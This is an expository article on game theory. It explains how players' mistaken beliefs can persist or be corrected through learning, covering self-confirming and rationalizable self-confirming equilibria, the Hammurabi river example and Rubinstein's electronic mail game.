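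Meulemans and colleagues accept that causal decision theory is correct for an agent that stands outside the system it is modelling. But they argue that an agent inside the system is also predicting its own decision, and nothing intervenes from outside. Treating the decision as an intervention would discard evidence about similar agents, which makes predictions worse and leaves copies of an agent with payoffs of 1 each instead of 2. Their choice is also practical, because today's AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and cannot easily be made to represent interventions.

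Causal and evidential theorists can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about which comparison makes a choice rational. A causal theorist can accept that the copy will almost certainly match her choice, and can update her forecast as soon as she has chosen. She denies only that this is a reason to cooperate, because with the copy's choice held fixed, defecting would still have given her a payoff 1 higher. She can also grant that evidential players end up with higher payoffs, and say that they were lucky to have partners who cooperated.

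### When the link is absent, or the game unknown

If a player's forecast of the others is the same for every action the player could take, including those never taken, the embedded best response is an ordinary best response. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a subjective embedded equilibrium with such beliefs is a subjective Nash equilibrium, their name for Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium. Some Nash equilibrium therefore produces the same play. Players also end up close to Nash play if their initial beliefs about themselves and others are independent and they meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. Independent beliefs correspond to α = 0 in the example, where the agents always defect.

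With linked beliefs, the equivalence between subjective and objective concepts fails even under perfect monitoring. The objective counterpart is an embedded equilibrium, in which all players use one shared distribution to judge what a departure would imply. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. If all players start from the same beliefs, though, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

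The contrast with ordinary beliefs disappears when players must also learn how the game works. Ordinary Bayesian players can then give probability α to the theory that the environment copies their choices. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such players also eventually cooperate when α is above m/(1 + m), because each thinks that cooperating *causes* the other to cooperate. That theory is false, but nothing they observe contradicts it.

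Treating one's own choices as evidence can also keep a player in a bad routine. The player may believe that departing from it would be a sign that they live in a universe with low payoffs, and so never depart. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when payoffs are unknown, any combination of deterministic strategies, however poor, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs.

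## Which mistaken beliefs survive learning and reasoning

Many ways of playing can be equilibria if players hold suitable beliefs, so a prediction depends on which false beliefs people could still hold after a long time. A player can discover that a belief is false by trying the action that would expose it, or by working out from the other players' payoffs that it cannot be true. Each method rules out some false beliefs that the other does not.

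### When learning ends in a self-confirming equilibrium

Suppose a large population of shopkeepers plays the L/R game, each against a new rival every day. Fudenberg and Levine set out what must be true of the shopkeepers for their play, once it settles, to be a self-confirming equilibrium.

Players' beliefs have to match what they have observed. A shopkeeper who has opened branches against a thousand rivals, 300 of whom started price wars, should expect a war about 30 per cent of the time. Bayesian learners end up with beliefs like this if they think they are sampling from a fixed population and that the order of encounters does not matter.

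Their initial opinions must be open to revision. Someone who starts out certain of a price war would still expect one after any number of peaceful openings, but a strong opinion short of certainty does not prevent learning. Suppose a shopkeeper starts out as confident as if he had already watched 30 rivals respond, 20 of them with price wars. He expects a war with probability 2/3. Thirty peaceful openings would lower this to 20/60, or 1/3, and after one more he would open branches for that day's payoff alone.

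Players must also not try to manipulate one another. A firm that starts a price war today to deter tomorrow's entrants is playing a repeated game, so its behaviour does not show what it would do in a one-off encounter. Random matching in a large population removes this motive.

Finally, experimentation has to fade. People who think the world is stable eventually have so much evidence that another test is not worthwhile. If rivals changed character every few years, continued testing would remain worthwhile.

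Under these assumptions, play may never settle, but if it does, it settles at a self-confirming equilibrium. For every self-confirming equilibrium to be a possible end point, people must also experiment very little from the start, because otherwise they might learn what happens off the path of play. Someone who cares only about today's payoff never experiments, so it is among impatient players that the full range of false beliefs can survive.

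### Why patient players reach Nash outcomes

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, treated experimentation as a choice that players make for their own benefit. In their model, a very large population fills each role in a game. Each player plays a fixed number of rounds against randomly chosen opponents, then leaves and is replaced by an inexperienced newcomer. Players see the moves in their own matches, but not those in other matches or what their opponents would have done off the path of play. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their discounted lifetime payoff.

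In a steady state of this model, the share of the population using each strategy stays constant, but individuals keep learning because each generation of newcomers has to repeat the discoveries of those who left. Levine and Fudenberg proved that if lives are long and players are very patient, the steady state is close to a Nash equilibrium.

The L/R game shows why patience matters. Suppose a young shopkeeper thinks that either all rivals would start price wars, with probability p, or none would, so that a single branch would settle the question. If the rivals turn out to be peaceful, he gets 3 in every round. If not, he gets 0 once and then goes back to 2. Over a long life his average payoff per round from trying is

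3(1 − p) + 2δp,

and this is at least 2 when

p ≤ 1/(3 − 2δ).

A shopkeeper who cares only about today (δ = 0) tries a branch if p is at most 1/3, the threshold from the one-shot game. The threshold rises to 0.83 with δ = 0.9 and to 0.98 with δ = 0.99. Only shopkeepers certain of a price war would hold back however patient they were. Rivals in fact tolerate branches, so patient shopkeepers learn this when young and choose R from then on.

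The general argument is similar. In a steady state that is not close to a Nash equilibrium, some players could do better by switching to another action, given how their opponents actually behave. They know from long experience what their usual action yields. A patient player will keep testing the alternative until there is strong evidence against it, which is unlikely to appear because the alternative is better.

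This undoes the agreement between the two business partners who each expected the arbitrator to favour the other. Suppose the arbitrator would really toss a fair coin, and each partner has a new colleague every round. A young partner who calls the arbitrator loses at most 1 compared with staying, and can call again next time. After enough tries, most partners will know that calling brings 1.5 on average, so staying for 1 cannot last.

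Fudenberg and Levine used simulations to study how patient a player needs to be to choose well between an old option that always pays 0 and a new one that pays 1 or −1 with fixed but unknown odds. They measured the share of rounds in which the player chose the better option, giving later rounds less weight. A player who knew the odds from the start would score 1.

| New option's true average payoff | Player's initial estimate | Score with δ = 0.5 | Score with δ = 0.9 |
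|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.000 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.475 |

In the first two rows the player is too pessimistic about a good option, and he either learns this quickly or never does. In the last two he is too optimistic about a bad option, so he tries it and always finds out in the end.

The simulated players with δ = 0.9 give up on the new option once its failures outnumber its successes by two, counting their initial beliefs as experience. The pessimist in the second row starts with the equivalent of one success and three failures, so he never tries an option that would succeed three times in four. The pessimist in the first row starts with two successes and three failures, so he tries the new option but returns to the old one for good if his first try fails. Under this rule, about two in three players like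 him eventually go back, although the new option succeeds 60 per cent of the time. More patient players would tolerate more failures and be less likely to abandon a good option.

### One step off the path and two

Players who experiment patiently learn the direct results of their own deviations, but they learn much less about play further off the equilibrium path, because the players who could discover more seldom get to move.

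A player who gets to move only when someone else experiments may learn almost nothing about her alternatives. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this in their survey with a rule under which everyone experiments in round t with probability 1/t. A player who moves in every round then makes on average about 7.5 experiments in the first 1,000 rounds and 14.4 in the first million. The number grows without limit, so he learns everything about his alternatives. A second player, who moves only when the first one experiments, experiments in round t with probability 1/t · 1/t = 1/t², and her expected total stays below 1.65 even if the game goes on forever.

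Subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium lies between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection. It is a Nash equilibrium in which, at every node one step off the path, the strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium of the subgame that starts there. A node is one step off the path if play does not reach it but does reach the node just before it.

The definition rules out (L,d) in the L/R game, where player 2's threat to play d is empty. Her node is one step off the path, and young shopkeepers who experiment with R will sometimes bring play there. She will then have to choose between payoffs of 1 and 0, and she will choose u.

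In *Superstition and rational learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) call any objectively false belief a "superstition" and argue that the superstitions that persist are those two or more steps off the equilibrium path. One of their examples is a three-player game that can be thought of as passing a parcel. Whoever keeps the parcel gets 1 and the others get 0. If all three pass it on, everyone gets 2.

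By backward induction, player 3 passes, so player 2 passes, and so player 1 passes. But suppose player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would keep the parcel. She would then keep it herself, so player 1, expecting this, keeps the parcel. Player 1's belief is correct, so testing it would only confirm it. Player 2's belief is false, but only player 3's choice could reveal the error, and player 3's node is two steps off the path. This is a subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium, although everybody would be better off if they all passed.

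One might expect a patient player 2 to test her belief. Suppose she gives probability r to the theory that player 3s always pass, and otherwise expects them always to keep the parcel. Passing once brings her 2r on average instead of 1. If player 3 passes, she gains 1 each later time that she gets the parcel. If she gets it with probability ε per round, the test is worth making when

r · ε · δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − 2r.

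With r = 0.1, she needs to get the parcel more than about once in twelve rounds if δ = 0.99, and once in 125 rounds if δ = 0.999. More patience lowers this threshold but does not remove it. If a typical player 1 passes the parcel ten times when young and then lives for 10,000 rounds, she gets it only once in 1,000 rounds. For any given level of patience, long enough lives make ε too small for the test to be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Levine's argument depends on letting lives grow long first and then letting patience approach its maximum.

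The theorem in the 2005 version of *Superstition and Rational Learning* covers games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, each player moves at most once on any path, and no player has two different actions that could bring them the same payoff. In such games, any subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium in which nobody except chance randomises has the same path as some limit of steady states with long-lived, patient players. Learning can therefore end at that path, but it need not. If such a game has no chance moves and at most two moves on any path, the possible end points are exactly the subgame-perfect outcomes.

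The condition about ties matters. Suppose player 1 can leave with 0 or stay, and player 2, who gets 0 either way, then gives him 1 or 0. Leaving is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if he is sure she would give him 0. But staying never gives him less than leaving, so he would stay if he thought she might give him 1, and leaving cannot be the result of learning. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture, but do not prove, that only subgame-confirmed equilibria can survive patient learning in larger games with observed deviators.

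### A river and a bolt of lightning

The title example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian king's laws. The second law required an accused man to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law makes sense to people who believe that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. But this raises the question of why a king who can persuade his subjects of that doesn't simply persuade them that lightning strikes criminals, which would save the expense of witnesses and trials.

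*Superstition and Rational Learning* models the law as a small game. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness must accuse either him or an innocent person. The accused drowns in the river with probability p, and if the accused survives, the witness dies. As an illustration, suppose p is 1/2 whether or not the accused is guilty, death has a payoff of −10, a crime is worth 4 to the criminal, and a false accusation is worth 1 to the witness.

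| | Expected payoff if the river is indifferent (true) | Expected payoff if the river spares the innocent (believed) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness accuses the criminal | −5 | −5 |
| Witness accuses an innocent person | −4 | −9 |

A witness who believes that the river reveals guilt accuses the criminal, who then expects 4 − 5 = −1 from his crime, compared with 0 from staying honest, so nobody commits crimes. A witness who knew that the river doesn't reveal guilt would lie, and crime would then have a higher payoff than honesty.

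In the steady-state model, young suspects commit a few crimes to see what happens. Witnesses accuse them and the river drowns half of them, so the suspects conclude that crime is not worthwhile, which is true as long as witnesses tell the truth. The witnesses hold a false belief about what the river does to the innocent. To discover their mistake, they would have to accuse innocent people, with an expected loss of 4 each time if the superstition were right. Crimes are also so rare that witnesses could hardly ever use what they learned. The false belief lasts because the river's treatment of the innocent is two steps off the equilibrium path.

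The belief that lightning strikes every criminal concerns events only one step off the equilibrium path. A young person who holds it can test it by committing a crime, even if everyone else behaves as usual. He finds that lightning is no more likely to strike him than before, and keeps committing crimes. The outcome in which nobody commits crimes is self-confirming for impatient people, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, so it does not survive learning by patient people.

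The code would not work without the river either. If the authorities always punished whoever the witness named and never punished the witness, she would gain 1 by lying whenever there was a crime. She would know this without any learning, and suspects would soon notice that criminals went free. The river keeps witnesses honest because its verdict is uncertain and they seldom get a chance to learn about it.

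The example simplifies a good deal. People who drown can't learn from it, so the players are better thought of as families or gangs that remember what happened to their members. The witness must have no control over whether a crime takes place, since a man who murders his wife and blames a stranger can test the river whenever he likes. Crimes committed for reasons outside the model, such as passion or need, must also be rare. If they occurred at a fixed rate, sufficiently patient witnesses would find it worth testing the river, and the superstition would collapse. For any given level of patience, though, the superstition survives if that rate is low enough.

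Models that assume more experimentation give stronger results. The survey and the 2005 paper mention work in which players try every action at a fixed rate forever, or in which everyone sees a single person's random change of behaviour. In simple games these assumptions lead to subgame perfection, and no superstition lasts. They fit people who make frequent mistakes or publish their results, but are less suited to people who bear the losses from their own experiments.

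### Experiments that point the wrong way

A false belief can also survive when people see experiments regularly, if the experiments are too small. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries, East and West, that want foreign investment. Each can offer investors a monopoly, such as strong patent protection, or make them compete. One multinational firm has two units to invest and can divide them between the countries.

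| One unit invested under | Country's payoff | Investor's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Competition | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An international agency, named after the World Intellectual Property Organization, sets policy for both countries and cares only about total welfare. It requires them to grant monopolies, but in one round out of ten a socialist government comes to power in one of the countries and refuses. The firm then puts both units in the other country.

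The agency's econometricians compare countries with and without monopolies. Countries without them get no investment and have a welfare of 0, while countries with them have a welfare of 3 in nine rounds out of ten and 6 in the tenth, which Fudenberg and Levine average to 3.3. (Counting each country separately gives about 3.16, since an ordinary round has two countries with monopolies.) This comparison appears to favor monopolies overwhelmingly, even though welfare would be 4 per country if neither offered one. The firm would still invest a unit in each country, because earning 1 is better than earning nothing.

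All the agency's data are correct. When one country abolishes monopolies and its neighbour does not, the investment it loses goes to the neighbour. Total welfare is 6 whether or not one government refuses. It would be 8 if both refused, but the agency never observes that. If each government refused independently one time in ten, both would refuse in one round out of a hundred, and the agency would learn the truth very slowly. Because at most one government refuses in any round, every new observation strengthens the wrong conclusion.

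This is why Fudenberg and Levine find the agency's mistake more believable than the mistake of Hahn's firms, who would soon correct theirs if they made small price changes. A firm without costs that sells 12 − p units a week at price p earns 32 a week when it charges 8. If it charges 7.9 for a week, it sells 4.1 units and earns 32.39. Each further small cut raises its earnings until the price reaches 6, where it earns 36.

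In Hahn's case a small experiment moves the firm's payoff in the same direction as a large one, so the firm can approach the truth through small steps. In the investment example, by contrast, reform in one country lowers that country's welfare from 3 to 0, while reform in both would raise it to 4. Small steps would not help every firm, because they lead only to a local maximum, and a firm whose profits had two peaks could stop at the lower one.

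### Reasoning from the others' payoffs

The agency does not need an experiment if it knows what the firm earns. Under competition, the firm earns 1 from each unit it invests and nothing from a unit it does not invest, so it would keep investing. Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium (RSCE) adds this kind of reasoning to experience.

Dekel and colleagues define it through "versions" of each player. A version of player i is a strategy together with a belief about the others' strategies. If i might have to move without knowing which node has been reached, the version also includes a belief about that. For each player i, let Vᵢ be a set of versions, which are the kinds of player that the others could reasonably think i is, whether or not such players exist. The sets are belief-closed if every strategy that a version of i expects from j is the strategy of some version in Vⱼ, or a mixture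 of such strategies. This means that players may expect only behaviour for which the other player could have a reason.

The actual strategies form an RSCE if there are belief-closed sets such that, for every version in them,

1. its strategy is a best response to its belief at every information set that the strategy does not itself rule out, and
2. its strategy and belief produce the actual distribution over outcomes.

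In an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium, the first condition would apply only to information sets on the path of play. Here it also applies to an unreached information set if another player could bring play there, but not if play could get there only after the player had departed from their own strategy. Someone who makes one surprising move may have payoffs that the others did not suspect, so the others have less reason to trust their predictions of that person's next move. Limiting the condition in this way also makes the concept robust to small doubts about payoffs.

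In the L/R game, player 2 cannot prevent play from reaching her node, so every version of her must play u if it does. Since the sets are belief-closed, every version of player 1 must expect u. He therefore chooses R, and L is not the outcome of any RSCE. Likewise, the shopkeeper stops fearing a price war once he knows his rival's payoffs and trusts her to act on them, even if he has never opened a branch.

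The partners' disagreement can survive this test, depending on the arbitrator's interests. Dekel and colleagues give the arbitrator a payoff of 0 for choosing L, x for choosing R when partner 1 called, and y for choosing R when partner 2 called. If x and y are both positive, the arbitrator would choose R whoever called. Both partners can work this out, so partner 2 calls. If both are negative, the arbitrator would choose L, so partner 1 calls. But if x is positive and y is negative, the arbitrator's best choice depends on who they think called, and the partners may disagree about that. Both can then stay, each reasonably believing that the arbitrator would favour the other.

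### An exporter, an agent and an inspector

RSCE requires more than applying self-confirming equilibrium and rationalizability one after the other. Dekel and colleagues prove this with an example that has the same structure as the following story. The story's payoffs are illustrative, but they give each player the same best responses as the original example.

An exporter can ship goods directly or offer them to an agent, who can accept and ship them or decline. An inspector at the port sees the goods arrive without knowing who shipped them, and either inspects them or lets them through without inspection.

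| | Exporter | Agent | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, waved through | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct, inspected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent declines | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent accepts, waved through | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent accepts, inspected | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The exporter wants to use the agent if the agent would accept. The agent wants to accept if the inspector is lenient. The inspector wants to wave through direct shipments and inspect the agent's.

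Suppose the exporter always ships directly and the inspector always lets the goods through. This is a Nash outcome, because the agent could plan to decline. The exporter would then get 0 instead of 1 from the agent, and the plan does not lower the agent's payoff, since no one makes him an offer.

The same behaviour is also rationalizable if one ignores what the players have observed, because each expectation has a possible reason behind it. The agent might decline because he expects an inspection, the inspector might inspect because she thinks the exporter uses the agent, and the exporter might use the agent if he expected the agent to accept.

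But the players have all seen that the inspector waves goods through, and RSCE requires every version of every player to know it. The agent would then accept an offer and get 2 rather than decline and get 1. The exporter knows the agent's payoffs and knows that the agent has seen the inspector's record, so he should expect the agent to accept. He therefore offers the agent the goods, and direct shipping does not last.

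The exporter needs both sources of knowledge. He could not rule out a refusal from experience alone, since he has never made an offer, and knowing the payoffs would not by itself rule out that the agent feared an inspection. With these payoffs, the only RSCE is a mixture in which the exporter offers the goods to the agent two times in three, the agent accepts half of the offers, and the inspector inspects half of the shipments.

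The argument works only if the path of play is public. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player knows the path, but here the exporter must also know that the agent knows it. If the agent could not learn how the inspector behaves, the exporter could reasonably expect the agent to decline.

In the parcel game, RSCE rules out mistaken beliefs that survive patient experimentation. Player 2 knows that player 3 prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1, so she expects him to pass. Player 1 can work this out too, so everyone passes. RSCE doesn't rule out the witnesses' mistake in the Hammurabi game, because that mistake is about a river, which has no payoffs from which they could predict its behavior.

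In games with at most two moves, where everyone sees earlier moves and payoffs have no ties, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium (RSCE) and subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium both agree with backward induction. In longer games, both can allow outcomes that backward induction rules out. Under RSCE, this can happen because the others may abandon their earlier beliefs about a player who makes an unexpected move. Under subgame-confirmed equilibrium, it can happen because players far from the equilibrium path have too little reason to experiment.

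### Beliefs that may not depend on the past

Some theories of rational play don't let history affect beliefs, so a player can't revise an opinion of someone after a surprising move. Harsanyi and Selten (1982), in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 3*, examined what follows from requiring certain desirable properties of a theory that selects one equilibrium for each game. Game theorists associate their approach with subgame consistency, which requires play in a subgame to depend only on the subgame itself, not on how the players reached it.

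The requirement rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round. The game that remains after any history is identical to the original, so the players must behave the same way after every history. Nothing Ann does today can change what Bob does tomorrow, so she plays as she would in a single encounter. Bob reasons the same way, and both defect in every round, however patient they are.

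Subgame perfection does not have this consequence. Two grim triggers form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, which makes defecting the best response. Subgame consistency still rules out this equilibrium, because the players would treat two identical subgames differently.

Learning from a partner's past play conflicts with subgame consistency. When Ann and Bob started out unsure whether they faced a grim trigger, each round of cooperation made them more confident that they did, so Ann's forecast after ten rounds differed from her forecast after one. Subgame consistency would require the two forecasts to be the same. Ann would also have to expect the same behavior from a partner who has just betrayed her as from one who never has.

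There is a case for the principle of letting bygones be bygones if the players are certain of each other's payoffs and reasoning. Past moves then change neither what they can do nor what they want, and a surprising move must be an accident. But if Ann has even a small doubt about what Bob wants, she can reasonably see his defection as evidence about him. The remaining rounds have the same tree and payoffs as before, but her beliefs about Bob have changed.

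## How small changes in the game move the set of equilibria

A small doubt about what Bob wants can change how Ann interprets his moves. The economist who models their game also has doubts, because nobody knows real people's payoffs, patience or information exactly. *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1987) therefore argues that an analyst should hesitate to reject an outcome if she can reject it in her own model but not in models arbitrarily close to it.

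### Two kinds of continuity

Suppose the games G₁, G₂, G₃, … have the same tree as a game G, and their payoffs converge to those of G. The set of equilibria may have either of two useful properties.

- Upper continuity: if σₙ is an equilibrium of Gₙ for every n, and these strategies approach σ, then σ is an equilibrium of G.
- Lower continuity: every equilibrium σ of G is the limit of equilibria of the games Gₙ, whichever sequence of games approaches G.

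With upper continuity, an analyst who studies G instead of a slightly different real game will not miss behaviour that is stable in all the nearby games. With lower continuity, every equilibrium she finds in G has a close counterpart in the nearby games.

Nash equilibrium has upper continuity. If some player could gain 0.1 by departing from σ in G, the same departure would gain nearly 0.1 in Gₙ for large n, so σₙ could not be an equilibrium there. The argument also works for correlated equilibrium, which compares expected payoffs in the same way. For self-confirming equilibrium, the argument must also cover beliefs. Some subsequence of the players' beliefs converges to a limit, and strategies that are best responses to the beliefs along the subsequence are also best responses to the limit. When n is large, every information set on the path of σ is also on the path of σₙ, so the limiting beliefs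 are correct at those information sets, as self-confirming equilibrium requires. Dekel and colleagues use a similar limiting argument for their own concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium (RSCE).

None of the three concepts has lower continuity, because a small change in payoffs can eliminate an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues give a game in which two players choose L or R at the same time. Both get 1 if both choose L, and both get 0 otherwise. Joint R is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone, so it is also a correlated and a self-confirming equilibrium. If the payoff from joint R falls to −0.001, L is strictly better whatever the other player does, and only joint L remains under any of the three concepts. If the payoff rises to 0.001 instead, joint R remains an equilibrium, and each player would lose by switching alone.

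An equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any small enough change in payoffs if each player strictly prefers what they are doing. In the L/R game, a shopkeeper who thinks a price war has a probability of 1/2 expects 2 from L and 1.5 from R. If every payoff changed by up to 0.25 in the direction least favourable to L, he would still have no reason to switch to R.

Correlated equilibrium is more robust to changes in the players' confidence in each other than to changes in their payoffs. Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2012), in *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*, assume a common prior and let each player believe that the others are rational with probability at least p. Any pattern of play is possible at p = 0, and only the correlated equilibria are possible at p = 1. Between these values, the set of possible patterns varies continuously with p, in both senses. Without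 the common prior, the assumption about rationality does not rule out any pattern of play.

### When staying out pays a little more or less

Let L pay player 1 an amount x in the L/R game, where so far x has been 2. R is worth 3(1 − p) to him, so he chooses L if

p ≥ 1 − x/3.

| x | Least probability of a price war that keeps him at L | Nash and self-confirming outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0 | L |
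| 2.1 | 0.30 | L or R |
| 2 | 0.33 | L or R |
| 1.9 | 0.37 | L or R |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | L or R |
| 0 | 1 | L or R |
| −0.1 | impossible | R |

The beliefs that support L change smoothly with x, and the set of possible outcomes stays the same as x falls from 3 to 0. At x = 0, only a shopkeeper who is certain of a price war stays out. Just below 0, no belief can justify staying out, because the worst he can get from R is 0, so L abruptly drops out of the set of outcomes. Under subgame perfection, the jump is at x = 3 instead, with R selected for every x below 3 and L for every x above it.

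A change that hardly affects the set of equilibria can still permanently change what people do. Suppose a shopkeeper cares only about today and believes that if he opened a branch, either all rivals would start price wars, with probability p = 0.35, or none would. Opening a branch (R) is worth 1.95 to him, so he stays out (L), which pays x = 2. If one bad day at home lowers x to 1.9, he opens a branch, finds that his rival tolerates it, and earns 3 a day from then on. He keeps the branch when x returns to 2. If shopkeepers' estimates of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bad day leads an additional 3 per cent or so of all shopkeepers to open branches, and none of these ever leaves.

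### A small chance of different payoffs

The players themselves may not be sure that the payoffs are what they seem. Fudenberg and colleagues model this with an elaboration of the game. Nature first picks one of several versions, which share the same tree but may differ in their payoffs, and each player learns something, or perhaps nothing, about which version it is. To count as approaching the original game, a sequence of elaborations has to meet three conditions:

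1. the number of versions and the size of the payoffs stay within fixed bounds,
2. the payoffs in the main version approach the original ones, and
3. the probability of the main version approaches 1.

Without a bound on payoffs, a version of the game with a probability of one in a thousand and a payoff of 1,000 would still add 1 to a player's expected payoff.

Suppose that, with a small probability ε, the game is a version in which a price war suits the rival. She then gets 1 from d and 0 from u, and the shopkeeper gets 3 from opening a branch however she responds. He knows which version they are in, but she does not. He opens a branch only in the rare version. A rival who sees a new branch therefore concludes that this is the rare version and starts a price war, which is why he stays out in the main version. Neither player makes an empty threat, and each would lose by acting differently.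 This holds for any positive ε, however small.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that suitable doubts about the other players can support any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, but cannot support anything that is not a Nash equilibrium. They give each player a small chance of being "crazy", meaning committed to some strategy. When anyone is crazy, the sane players do best by following the equilibrium. After an unexpected move, everybody concludes that someone is crazy, so the sane players keep following the equilibrium, including the parts that would otherwise have been foolish.

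In these examples one player knows something about another's payoffs that the other does not. A shopkeeper with a market survey might have such knowledge, but the assumption is often far-fetched. Under the narrower assumption of independent elaborations, each player has private information only about their own payoffs, and this information is independent of the other players'. The rival then knows that a price war would hurt her, and the shopkeeper can expect u with probability at least 1 − ε, so L again drops out of the L/R game.

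Dekel and colleagues show that independent doubts still matter in games where a player moves twice. Their game fits this story. The founder of a small firm can work alone (L) or invite an investor to join (R). The investor can decline or join. If she joins, the founder decides whether to finish or abandon the project.

| | Usual founder | Rare founder | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder works alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
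| Investor declines | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Investor joins, founder finishes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Investor joins, founder abandons | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the rare founder, backward induction implies that the founder would finish the project, so the investor would join, so the founder invites her and both get 2. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the founder works alone because the investor plans to decline, expecting the founder to abandon the project, but it is not subgame perfect.

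Now let the founder be of a rare type with probability ε. The rare type enjoys the attention an invitation brings and dislikes finishing things, so he always sends an invitation and would abandon the project. If usual founders work alone, every invitation comes from the rare type, so the investor declines and gets 1 instead of 0. A usual founder would therefore get 0 from sending an invitation, so he works alone and gets 1. All players now act optimally at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The founder therefore works alone with probability 1 − ε, an outcome that subgame perfection excluded in the original game.

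The doubt adds this outcome without removing the other one. If usual founders send invitations, the investor expects 2(1 − ε) from joining, which is at least 1 when ε is at most 1/2.

The plausibility of the revived outcome depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose usual founders send an invitation by accident with probability y, and would then finish the project. The investor should decline only if at least half of all invitations come from rare founders, that is, if ε ≥ (1 − ε)y. If one founder in a thousand is rare, usual founders must send accidental invitations no more than about once in a thousand times. Otherwise the investor should join, and a usual founder who knows this should invite her.

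RSCE allows the founder to work alone even in the original game. His second decision cannot arise if he works alone, so the investor need not expect him to act sensibly after a surprising invitation. Dekel and colleagues prove that RSCE is robust to independent elaborations, meaning that limits of RSCE in the elaborated games are RSCE in the original. They also prove that RSCE is no larger than this robustness requires, because each one is the limit of equilibria of slightly elaborated games in which everyone acts optimally at every information set. The elaborations in their proof give each player an unlikely second type who is indifferent between all outcomes, so is willing to do anything.

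Robustness in this sense is upper continuity. A different doubt about the founder's payoffs can destroy the outcome that the rare founder supports. Suppose that, with probability ε, the founder is an enthusiast who gets 2 from having an invitation declined and 4 from finishing the project. He always invites and finishes. A usual founder who sent an invitation would finish too, so the investor does best to join. Usual founders can see that investors join, so they start sending invitations, however small ε is.

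The robustness result also depends on the doubts being independent. Dekel and colleagues give the last decision to a third player, an engineer who has the same payoffs as the founder and decides whether to finish the project. Nobody moves twice, and the investor learns nothing about the engineer from a surprising invitation, so RSCE allows only the outcome in which the founder invites, the investor joins and the engineer finishes. But suppose that, with probability ε, the founder and the engineer are both of the rare type, and both know it. An invitation then gives the investor reason to doubt that the engineer will finish. The investor declines, and usual founders work alone with a probability close to 1, an outcome that RSCE excludes. An analyst who felt sure that such correlated doubts were much less likely than others could make sharper predictions, but Dekel and colleagues write that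 they have "no such confidence".

### The last message

Players can also be sure of the payoffs but unsure what others know about those payoffs. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players facing one of two coordination games, only one of whom is told which game it is. The version below simplifies his payoffs and takes its starting probabilities and the names Lizzi and Joanna from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

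Each player can take a safe action, worth 0, or a risky one. The risky action yields 2 if conditions are good and both players take it, and −4 otherwise. If conditions are good and the other player takes the risk with probability q, the risky action is worth 2q − 4(1 − q) on average, so it does at least as well as the safe one only if q is at least 2/3.

Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi finds out which. If they are good, her computer sends Joanna a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The network loses each message with probability 0.01, and the exchange stops at the first loss, on average after about a hundred messages. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

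1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that conditions are bad and plays safe.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, then either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or Lizzi's message got lost (0.49 · 0.01 = 0.0049). Joanna thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that conditions are good, and plays safe.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message, she knows that conditions are good. Either her message got lost (0.01) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099). The first possibility is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna plays safe. Lizzi therefore thinks Joanna will take the risk with a probability of at most 0.4975. She needs 2/3, so she plays safe.
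4. If Joanna's computer has sent exactly one message, she makes the same calculation about Lizzi and plays safe.

The argument extends to any number of messages. After fifty confirmations each way, both women know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of steps, yet both still play safe. Playing safe is the only equilibrium at any positive rate of loss. If the network never lost a message, good conditions would be common knowledge, and taking the risk together would also be an equilibrium, worth 2 to each. Lower continuity fails because this second equilibrium exists when the loss rate is zero but not when it is slightly above zero.

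This can happen even when bad conditions are rare. If they have probability 0.01, Joanna thinks conditions are good with probability 0.4975 when she hears nothing. That is still too low, and the rest of the chain follows as before.

*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) obtains a result like Rubinstein's for a continuum of players who must choose which of two places to attack. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) find in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* that the effect can depend on who talks to whom. In their model, each person receives a noisy signal about conditions and then learns the signals of everyone within r steps in a social network. A person benefits from taking a risky action only if conditions are good and all of their immediate neighbours take it too.

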